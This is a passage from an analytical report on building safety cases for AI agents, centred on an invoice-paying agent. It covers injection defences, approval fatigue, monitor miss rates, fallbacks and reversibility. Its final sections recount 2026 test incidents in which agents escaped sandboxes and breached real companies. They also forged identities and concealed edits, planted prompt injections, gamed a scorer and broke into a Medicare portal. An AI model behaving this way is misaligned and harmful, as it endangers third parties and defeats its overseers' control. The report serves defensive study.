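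| Kolluri and colleagues | Prudentia on WASP's GitLab tasks, o4-mini | 25.0% → 0% | 64.6% → 72.9% |
| Du and colleagues | RATION on DTap, GPT-5.4 | 38.7% → 16.5% | Same or higher |
| Hossain and colleagues | Automatic gate on their own test, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% → 5.0% | 86.7% → 83.3% |

Li and colleagues built the AgentDyn benchmark because they thought earlier tests did not challenge defences enough. Its 60 tasks average about seven steps, and each requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction found along the way, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Progent had trouble choosing permissions from the larger set of tools, and by the later steps it blocked almost every useful action. CaMeL, a system that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside text, stopped every attack but completed no tasks.

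Those figures may overstate the loss in an office, because Li and colleagues used models that are now old and told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. But the contrast with Hong and colleagues' results makes sense. An airline's booking agent has a fixed job and a few tools, so its developers can write the rules in advance. An AgentDyn agent finds out what it needs to do as it works, from the same kind of outside text that an attacker would use.

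The invoice agent does both kinds of work. Matching invoices to orders and proposing payments is like the airline's work, and strict limits should do little to reduce the agent's usefulness there. Resolving a dispute or finding a new supplier is more like the tasks in AgentDyn. The company would do best to split these jobs between two agents and give the second one no access to payments, because a single set of rules would be too loose for the first job or too tight for the second.

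### Whether the check itself holds

An action limit is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four agents, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming messages, so nothing protected the access controls if an attacker took over the message-processing code. OpenClaw alone had more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities within months of its release in November 2025.

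These are serious failures of the second and fourth premises, but operating systems had the same problems, and engineers know how to handle them. Pirch and colleagues recommend separating the parts of the system so that a fault in one doesn't give control of the others. For the invoice agent, this separation could be very strong. The company can ask its bank to enforce the payment limit, and keep the bank password in a small payment program that the agent can't read or change. A flaw in the agent's software would then leave the limit intact.

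The company also needs a complete list of the ways the agent can cause a payment. Shi and colleagues warn that the version of Progent that runs between an agent and its outside tools can't control tools built into the agent. David and colleagues write that a monitor must be placed where it can observe what the rule covers. A monitor with access only to encrypted traffic can detect which website the agent contacted, but not whether the agent read a page or submitted a form. The list should also include people. If a clerk pays whatever the agent recommends, those payments have no limit unless the company sets one for the clerk.

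Most tests of action limits have used fixed attacks, not attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports a small exception. With a weak open model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since it comes from one model and one handmade attack.

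### Human approval

Most designs send the remaining decisions to a person because people can judge meaning and fixed rules can't. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual order. Software first blocks whatever the rules forbid, then approves low-risk actions, and a person reviews only what is left. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it.

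The person supervising an agent is often a weak check on it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They mostly chose "ask", then approved what the agent proposed. This group personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked about 20 percentage points more of the excessive actions, but had to answer 18 prompts instead of about 11.

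Fatigue explains part of this. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval.

Better approval prompts help people refuse harmful actions. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse agents' proposals, half of which were harmful. With an ordinary prompt, which described only the next step, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the harmful proposals. This fell to 32.5% when they could also see the user's original restriction and a full log, and to 24.2% when the prompt showed what the action would do in combination with earlier ones, although the study was too small to be sure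 that this last improvement was real. The median decision took 33 seconds with the best prompt and 16 with the ordinary one.

A safety case that relies on approval should therefore include a measured error rate for the approver. Even 24.2% may be optimistic for an office, where harmful requests are rare and people stop expecting them. The company can at least limit the number of decisions. It receives 20,000 invoices a year, or about 80 each working day, and reviewing them all at 33 seconds each would take 44 minutes a day. If only the 5% that don't match their orders need review, the approver has four a day and enough time to telephone each supplier on a number the company already holds. The call is a much better check than carefully reading the screen because it uses a separate source.

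### A buffer for messages

Drone regulation limits the machine's actions and also plans for that limit failing. Under SORA, a risk assessment method that European and British regulators use, the operator defines a volume of air for the planned flight and a contingency volume around it. If the drone strays into the contingency volume, the operator brings it back or lands it. A ground buffer surrounds both, in case the drone leaves them and comes down. Under a simple rule, the buffer is at least as wide as the drone's height, so a drone flying at 100 metres needs a buffer at least 100 metres wide. The operator has to count the people in the buffer when assessing the risk, or keep uninvolved people out of it.

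The buffer works because a failing drone can travel only a limited distance, so the operator can make a safety claim about people beyond the buffer without knowing anything about them. Distance doesn't limit software in this way, because an email reaches a stranger in another country as quickly as a colleague at the next desk. A list of approved recipients resembles the flight volume but has no buffer around it, so if the list fails, the message can go to anyone.

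Time can do some of the work of distance. The company could hold every outgoing message for a few hours in an outbox that the agent can't control. A message there has harmed nobody yet, and staff can delete it. If the agent sends r messages an hour, the outbox holds each for h hours, and staff notice a fault d hours after it begins, the number that get out is

r × (d − h)

or none if h is at least as long as d. At 20 messages an hour, with a four-hour hold and a fault that staff notice after six hours, 40 messages reach outsiders. A six-hour hold would have stopped them all. The width of this buffer therefore has to match how quickly the company notices faults, much as the drone's has to match its height. A plausible false statement that nobody notices gets through however long the outbox holds it.

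The same delay can protect payments, and suppliers who expect their money in 30 days will hardly notice. A delay is less useful on the web, where a form the agent submits may change a record at once. There the company could let the agent read pages but not submit anything, and limit how many requests it makes so that it doesn't burden small sites.

The company could add a restriction based on the Civil Aviation Authority's definition of an uninvolved person, which depends on what the operator has told people. It could let the agent write only to suppliers who know that they are dealing with an agent and how to reach a person if it makes a mistake. But unlike a crashed drone, which stays where it falls, a message can be forwarded to anyone, so the buffer has to come before the first outside reader.

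## Conditional claims, monitoring and fallback

Action limits and delays reduce what the company has to assume about outsiders, but some assumptions always remain. For example, the company still has to assume that whoever answers the supplier's telephone is honest and that the bank pays the account named in the order. The company's safety claim is therefore conditional on these assumptions, and the safety case should state them alongside the claim.

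### Writing the boundary as a contract

An assume–guarantee contract has the form "if A holds, the system delivers G". One contract for the invoice agent might be:

- **Assumption A:** the invoice comes from the supplier it names, and its details are correct.
- **Guarantee G:** the company pays the right supplier the right amount, once.

When a claim of safe operation (G) rests on an assumption (A), the probability of safe operation is at least P(A) × P(G | A).

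Suppose the assumption A holds for 98% of invoices, and the agent delivers the guarantee G for 99.9% of those. That covers 0.98 × 0.999 = 97.9% of invoices and leaves up to about 2.1% without a guarantee. At 20,000 invoices a year, that is about 420, of which 400 break the assumption and only about 20 are agent failures when the assumption holds. Halving the agent's error rate would remove about 10 of the 420, compared with 200 for halving the number of invoices that break the assumption. Engineers tend to work on the agent's error rate because the agent is the part they can test.

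The 98% was measured on past invoices, and thieves can change the rate. If they send an extra 2,000 forgeries next year, only 19,600 of 22,000 invoices, or 89%, will satisfy A, even though the agent and the honest suppliers haven't changed. Thieves can also forge the invoices with the largest amounts.

P(G | A) can shift in the same way if G depends on the model's judgement. Tests by Lei and colleagues showed that a model can miss far more off-topic requests when they are disguised. A company should therefore split an assumption like A before assigning it a probability. It should separate suppliers' typing errors, which it can count, from stolen mailboxes, which require an attacker model or an action limit.

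### Three layers of contracts

Bensalem and colleagues build a whole agent's safety argument from three such contracts. A separate layer of software enforces each one at a different time:

- The user layer checks the agent's plan before the agent observes the world. It assumes that an authorised person made the request, and guarantees that the plan fits the request and breaks no policy.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are inside the ODD and sets how much freedom the agent has there.
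- The functional layer enforces limits while the agent acts.

Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. In the care robot example, the user layer rejects a plan that would take the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. Later, the functional layer holds the robot still when a resident steps into the corridor. If moved furniture blocks the way, the functional layer reports the problem upwards so the agent can make a new plan.

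The chain rule of probability gives the chance that all three guarantees hold:

P(safe) = p(U) × p(O | U) × p(F | U and O)

Here p(U) is the chance that the user layer delivers its guarantee, p(O | U) is the chance that the operational layer does so when the user layer has, and the last term is the chance that the functional layer does so when both others have. With illustrative figures from Bensalem and colleagues, the result is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857. The formula is exact even if the layers' failures are related, but the company must measure each later layer on cases where the earlier ones delivered their guarantees.

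A company that has only tested the layers separately can still calculate a lower bound. In the worst case the layers never fail on the same task, so their failure rates add up:

P(safe) ≥ max(0, p(U) + p(O) + p(F) − 2)

If three layers each work on 99% of tasks, at most 3% of tasks involve a failure, so at least 97% are safe. The bound is much weaker for less reliable layers. If they work on 95%, 90% and 92% of tasks, it is 77%. If the operational layer then drops from 90% to 75%, the bound falls to 62%, and improving both other layers to 99% raises it only to 73%.

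Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that adds the chances of each pair of layers failing together. The result is an upper bound because it exceeds the true value by the chance that all three layers fail at once, but they call it a lower bound. In their table, the formula gives 0.830, while the exact figure is 0.826. A company shouldn't use it to support a safety claim.

Finding the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so the usual statistics for independent trials don't apply. Bensalem and colleagues accept that their formulas are a target for certification and can't yet be used as certificates.

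### Are three layers really required?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that any adequate design needs these three stages because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. An operator can compare a plan with policy before the agent acts. Nobody knows whether the world is inside the ODD until the agent has observed it, or whether a movement is safe until the robot is moving. They argue that a design with fewer stages either makes some check without the information it needs or performs the checks in sequence inside one component, which still has three layers but hides the boundaries between them.

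The claim is hard to refute because any single program that does all three jobs counts as three layers. The argument also assumes that a robot's policy check has to come before any observation, because physical actions are generally irreversible. A robot may have to enter a corridor to see what is in it. The invoice agent, however, can read the order, the contract and the business register without changing any of them, so one program could check policy, conditions and limits together just before each payment. A payment also has no stage that resembles a robot's movement, so a separate functional layer would have little to do.

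Bensalem and colleagues regard training safety into the model as a useful addition to contracts but doubt that it can replace them, because certifiers need something they can check. Adaptive attacks have succeeded against trained models, which supports this doubt.

Bensalem and colleagues prefer yes-or-no guarantees to probabilities where such guarantees are achievable, but argue that a language model's randomness and imperfect observation rule them out for a whole system. They are right about the whole system, but the invoice agent's most valuable guarantee is narrower and can be yes-or-no, because a payment system that rejects unconfirmed accounts does so whatever the model writes.

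They also concede that three checks in sequence take time, which hardly matters for an invoice, and that a layer could be perfectly safe by blocking everything. They cite one system that kept most of its usefulness, but in the AgentDyn tests strict defences stopped nearly all useful work. The three layers are a good guide to which checks might be missing, and they may well be the minimum for a robot, but the case for exactly three is weak for office software.

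### Sorting assumptions about third parties

Probabilities don't tell a manager what to do when an assumption fails. For that, the company can sort its assumptions by what makes them true:

1. **Enforced:** the company's own systems make it true whatever outsiders do.
2. **Secured by contract or law:** someone has a duty to make it true, and the company has a remedy if they don't.
3. **Monitored:** the company can detect a failure early enough to prevent serious harm.
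4. **Hoped for:** none of these applies.

The company should then name the person who acts if the assumption fails.

| Assumption | What supports it | Who acts if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No outsider can add an account to the payment list | Enforced by the payment system | The payments engineer stops all payments |
| The bank pays the account named in the order | Contract | The finance manager claims against the bank |
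| The vendor gives notice before it changes the model | Contract, plus a daily check of the version | The agent's owner suspends the agent until it passes its tests again |
| The business register is online and current | Monitored | The clerk on duty checks new suppliers by hand |
| About 0.3% of invoices have the wrong bank details | Monitored with a monthly sample | The owner of the safety case lowers the payment limits |
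| An email from a supplier's usual address comes from that supplier | Hoped for | Nobody will know in time, so payments must not depend on it |
| The person who answers the supplier's telephone is honest | Hoped for | The finance manager asks the bank to recall the payment, and the payment limit caps the loss |

A contract is effective at constraining a bank, which has money and a reputation to lose, but hardly constrains a thief. The company should therefore treat an assumption that adversaries won't do something as hoped for, even if its terms of business forbid it. Monitoring also helps little if it detects a theft only after the money is gone.

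The last two rows show that a good control usually reduces how much has to be trusted. With the telephone call, the company no longer has to trust every email, only the person who answers. That risk is much smaller, because a thief would need an accomplice at the supplier or control of its telephone line. A safety case can include a hope like this if something else limits the harm.

### Noticing when the agent leaves its boundary

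*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to monitor several assumptions together. Engineers first prove that a system is safe under listed assumptions, then give each assumption a monitor that estimates the probability that it currently holds. The estimates can be multiplied to give a combined confidence, among other methods. If the invoice agent's monitors give 0.99 for the register being current, 0.98 for the attachment being readable and 0.95 for the supplier's contract being in force, the combined confidence is about 0.92. The company might have the agent stop whenever the combined confidence falls below 0.95.

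Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle. Nobody was trying to fool the monitors in either test. They measure overconfidence separately from other errors because "false alarms are safe, but missed alarms are not". A single false alarm is safe, but people who receive many stop reading them.

Anthropic has published error rates for a monitor in regular use. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model checks actions that could do real damage before the agent takes them. By default, the monitor trusts only the code repository that the agent is working in, but users can list other websites, storage and services as inside their boundary. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had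 gone beyond what its user wanted. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The better setting depends on the job. Suppose the invoice agent handles 20,000 invoices a year and leaves its boundary on 100 of them, and its monitor has the same error rates.

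| Monitor | Missed exits a year | False alarms a year | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 7 | About 1,690 | 5% |
| Both stages | 17 | About 80 | 51% |

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions a day, so the first setting would interrupt it constantly. For the finance team, 1,690 false alarms is about seven each working day. That may be worth it to catch ten more exits if each exit could cost thousands of pounds. But with 19 in 20 alarms false, the team will start dismissing them unless each alarm requires a step that can't be done absent-mindedly, such as a phone call.

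The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. An outsider's text therefore can't reach the monitor directly, and the agent's explanations can't sway its decisions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it took one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. An invoice agent's monitor could similarly take "sort out this supplier's account" as permission to change the supplier's bank details.

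Checking actions one at a time will not reveal slow changes, such as a rise in the share of invoices with wrong details. To detect such changes, UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes these as a systematic way to collect possible violations of safety claims. An indicator for the invoice agent might be the monthly rate of wrong bank details, with an alarm at 0.5%.

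### Stopping a car and stopping an agent

Once a monitor detects an exit, the system needs a fallback. Bloomfield and Rushby give the classic example of a faulty train that fails safely by stopping. The equivalent for an automated car is the mitigated risk condition in the UN regulations, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition.

Stopping can endanger other people. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks, and many Waymo taxis stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening, and tow truck operators spent hours moving the cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of stopped taxis could block the emergency services.

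Waymo said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic signals but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed (quoted in Smith, *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Smith, a legal scholar, wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to set a minimum standard, so that a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't does not count as having reached one.

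An invoice agent can create the same kind of backlog. If the business register goes offline and the agent passes every invoice to the finance team, the team has 80 cases a day instead of four. At ten minutes a call, that is more than 13 hours of work a day. The safety case has to show that the team can handle everything arriving at once, or that the invoices can wait.

Stopping an agent also causes a problem that parking a car doesn't. Suppose a monitor stops the invoice agent after it has sent a payment order but before it has recorded the payment. The ledger still lists the invoice as unpaid, so the next run pays it again. Restoring the agent from a saved copy can make this worse, because it erases the agent's memory of the payment without reversing the payment itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated double payments and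 unauthorised mail forwarding after such restorations.

According to the same paper, repeating an interrupted action is safe if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't happen, if a second attempt has no further effect, or if something removes duplicates. The company can meet the last condition by giving each payment a reference number that the bank accepts only once.

The fallback should therefore block new actions immediately and then finish or reverse the open transaction. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should handle the open transaction, since the agent may have stopped because somebody hijacked it.

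### What the company can undo

Database engineers have long used sagas, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes as long transactions divided into small ones, each with a compensating operation that undoes its effects. For the invoice agent, cancelling an order compensates for placing it. The paper criticises an earlier system for asking a language model to find the right compensating operation, since the model can make one up. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes writing the compensation into the same policy that permits the action. This seems sensible because someone has to consider how to undo an action before allowing it, although some actions have no compensation and a compensating step can fail.

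Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom to allow for each.

| Class | Possible example for the invoice agent | Suggested freedom |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Reads a purchase order | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Edits a private draft after saving the old version | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable at a known, limited cost | Places an order that the company can cancel for £20 | Ask, or use an approved budget |
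| R3, hard to recover | Pays the wrong account, and the bank may recall the money | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The last condition often fails. For example, outsiders who have read a message can still remember it after the agent deletes it.

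Restoring an old version can also destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, replacing a whole file with its saved copy erased someone else's later edit every time. A method that compared the versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. The invoice agent could similarly delete a new address entered by a supplier if it restored an older version of the supplier's record.

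The class of an action is partly a matter of judgement. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with help from an AI model and agreed with only 75, mostly choosing a less reversible class for the others. The classes also ignore severity, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. Any email to an outsider is R4, even "we have received your invoice". If a company required approval for every such email, staff would soon approve everything without reading it. Pre-approved wording would be a better control.

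Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, as classified by Anthropic's own model. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. A much larger share of actions will be irreversible for an agent that mainly pays and writes to outsiders, and it may have few tools for undoing mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

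### Handing over to a person

Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the monitor blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. If no user is present, the program ends. This design is reasonable, but the person may be a worse check than the monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and the monitor stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught only six commands that the monitor had allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the monitor alone.

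Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and testers in an artificial project may care less than an employee with real money at stake. The decline over a session is still a good reason not to ask people for a long series of small approvals. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people are more attentive when they can see the whole job.

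The case that the invoice agent hands to the clerk should therefore include what the agent has already done, which steps are still open, what set off the alarm, and when the supplier expects payment. Software should compile this from the logs, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary. The clerk also needs the authority to leave the invoice unpaid, and the agent should pause its work overnight if nobody is there to receive the case.

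### Telling the people affected

A fallback that protects only the company is incomplete. If the agent has falsely told six customers that a supplier committed fraud, stopping the agent prevents further messages but doesn't undo the harm already done to the supplier. The company also has to send those customers a correction and tell the supplier what happened, preferably the same day, with the name of someone who can answer questions.

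The company operating an agent has to know whom the agent reached. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that an operator who finds a false record can list everything that followed from it. If the agent took a wrong account number from a directory, the company could find every payment and email that used it, including those that nobody has complained about.

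Smith advised Waymo to explain what happened and why, including what it doesn't yet know, then say what it will do to prevent similar incidents, and later report when it has done so. The same advice would suit an operator of agents. Lawyers may prefer to wait until the facts are certain, but a supplier that is losing customers can't wait that long.

### When to reopen the safety case

Exponent (2026) recommends that makers of automated vehicles connect their safety claims to the ODD and the concept of operations, so that a change in either shows which claims need another look. An operator of agents can do the same, and four kinds of change should always reopen the case:

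- **A new model.** Bensalem and colleagues note that the contracts can stay the same, but the operator has to measure their probabilities again. Limits that the bank or the payment system enforces don't need new evidence unless they changed too.
- **A new tool.** It may open another route to a harmful action, alone or in combination with existing tools. An agent that could already read contracts becomes much more dangerous when it can also post files to the web.
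- **A new class of counterparty.** When the first supplier starts using an agent, the measured rate of human typing errors no longer describes all the invoices, and the company has to sort its assumptions again.
- **An incident or a near miss.** As with the taxis in the freeway closure, the company first has to establish whether the agent was inside its boundary. If it wasn't, the company also needs to know which assumption failed.

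Until the review is complete, the company can let the agent draft payments but not send them. The review should cover only the claims that depend on the change, because staff will be tempted not to report small updates if each one triggers a full reassessment.

The company decides when to change its own model and tools, but a supplier can change how it works without telling anyone. The company can require notice in the contract and watch for signs of a change, such as replies that used to take a day now arriving within seconds at three in the morning.

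## Incidents in which AI tests reached real third parties

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents in their tests had attacked people and companies outside those tests. Most of the agents were trying to solve cybersecurity challenges in which a model has to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure everything the models could do. Such a test is acceptable only if it cannot harm outsiders, so each test relied on that assumption, whether or not anyone had written it down.

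### AISI: open internet access on purpose

AISI tested seven models on two practice networks in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. AISI meant them to attack only the practice network, but no technical barrier confined them to it, and their instructions did not tell them to leave the rest of the internet alone or to avoid deceiving people.

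In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also planted instructions for other people's AI coding tools to read, a prompt injection attack by the system under test.

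The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the agents in real time.

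AISI had assumed that agents would use the internet only to fetch what they needed for the challenge. It had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That rate is a poor guide to how the model would behave elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its scope, although agents misbehaved in runs with correct instructions too.

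### Anthropic: an internet connection by mistake

In Anthropic's tests, the boundary was in the instructions but not in the network. An outside partner had built the exercises, and every prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic describes four incidents, covering seven runs:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
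- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did so in four runs, downloading users' data in bulk and deleting records.
- An internal research model broke into third-party accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic found all four incidents in old transcripts. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found the first three, which the company disclosed on 30 July. That search missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. This is Anthropic's own account, but METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with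 access to transcripts and staff.

The assumption that the network matched its description in the prompt was wrong. It is among the easiest assumptions to check, because a short program inside the test environment can try to reach an outside address before each run and cancel the run if it connects.

### OpenAI: agents that broke out and reached Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package server that could download from the internet.

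OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used the server to post messages for agents in other sandboxes, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They were looking for answers to their test and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Between 10 and 13 July they used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and then broke into the company's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

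*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved in the unsanctioned communication. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two METR staff found that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI adds that this effort was pointless, because the agents had studied the public version of the scorer, and the version OpenAI used lacked the check they were trying to get past. The inquiry was short, with six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's 2026 repost of the report.

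OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to a test whose agents were misusing the package server, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents found another route the next day. The alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

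OpenAI had assumed that its sandboxes would hold and that a failure in one would be confined to that sandbox. The second assumption matters more as tests grow. If 1,200 agents independently tried to escape and each sandbox had a 99.9% chance of containing its agent, the chance of at least one escape would be about 70%. With a shared message board, the first agent to escape can then tell all the others how.

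### The Medicare portal: an internal run with an ordinary task

On 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an internal agent that lacked the safeguards of public models and had been asked to research medical spending. OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The incident therefore happened during an internal evaluation or training run with an ordinary research task, not during a cybersecurity test or work for a customer.

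The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then got past the Medicare portal's access controls, read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been affected.

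OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The team emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the next day. People affected by an agent need to be told much sooner than this.

The failed assumption was that an agent doing research would access only public information. Of these incidents, this one is the closest to normal office use, because the task gave the agent no reason to attack anything.

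### Three kinds of boundary failure

| Incident | Intended boundary | Why it failed | Time before the operator noticed | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Attack only the practice network | Nobody imposed it | 3 days | Blocking all other destinations |
| Anthropic | No internet access | Somebody misconfigured it | About seven months in the oldest case | Testing the connection before each run |
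| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No internet access and no contact between sandboxes | The agents broke through it | 9 days from the first use of Hugging Face credentials | Removing the shared server's route to the internet |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Research medical spending | The agent broke through the agency's access controls | Up to 54 days | Limiting the agent to reading public pages |

These failures call for different repairs to a safety case. AISI's boundary statement had to change, since it would have been wrong even if everything had worked as planned: open internet access put real people within reach. Anthropic's statement described a safe test, but a different test ran, so the safety case needed evidence that the two matched. OpenAI had a sensible boundary and a mechanism to enforce it, but needed a stronger mechanism because the AI being tested was searching for weaknesses.

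Driving has no close equivalent to that last problem. A taxi can leave its ODD by mistake, but it does not spend days looking for a way past its limits. An operator testing a capable agent has to include the agent itself in the attacker model, as Barrett and colleagues did for their fictional robot maker, even if every outsider is harmless.

Most of the incidents also involved tasks that the agent could not finish in the permitted way, or thought it could not. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's agents had the faulty prompt, and Opus 4.6 could not abort its run. *ScopeBench* had found a milder form of the same weakness, in which models strayed from their instructions because they could not reach the goal by following them. A test therefore needs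 an acceptable way for the agent to give up, such as a command that ends the run and records the task as unsolved, and the scoring must not reward cheating more than giving up.

### Whether the models thought their targets were fictional

In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. Some evidence supports this explanation. The prompts had told the models that the systems were simulated, and Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered its mistake. If belief was the main cause, better information should prevent such attacks.

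Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI in October. They went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious change and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task. The edits stated or suggested, in up to 16 places, that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. The researchers then let the model continue, while a simulator generated the results of its actions so that nobody was in danger.

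The edits did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 completed, attempted or prepared an attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope after only about four edits. Of the other six models in the main comparison, all but Opus 5.5 also often attacked in circumstances where they gave this answer.

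When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 runs (12%), a large drop. The prohibition evidently affected the model's behavior much more than facts about who would be hurt. This is a reason to write prohibitions into the task, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for a control that strangers' safety depends on.

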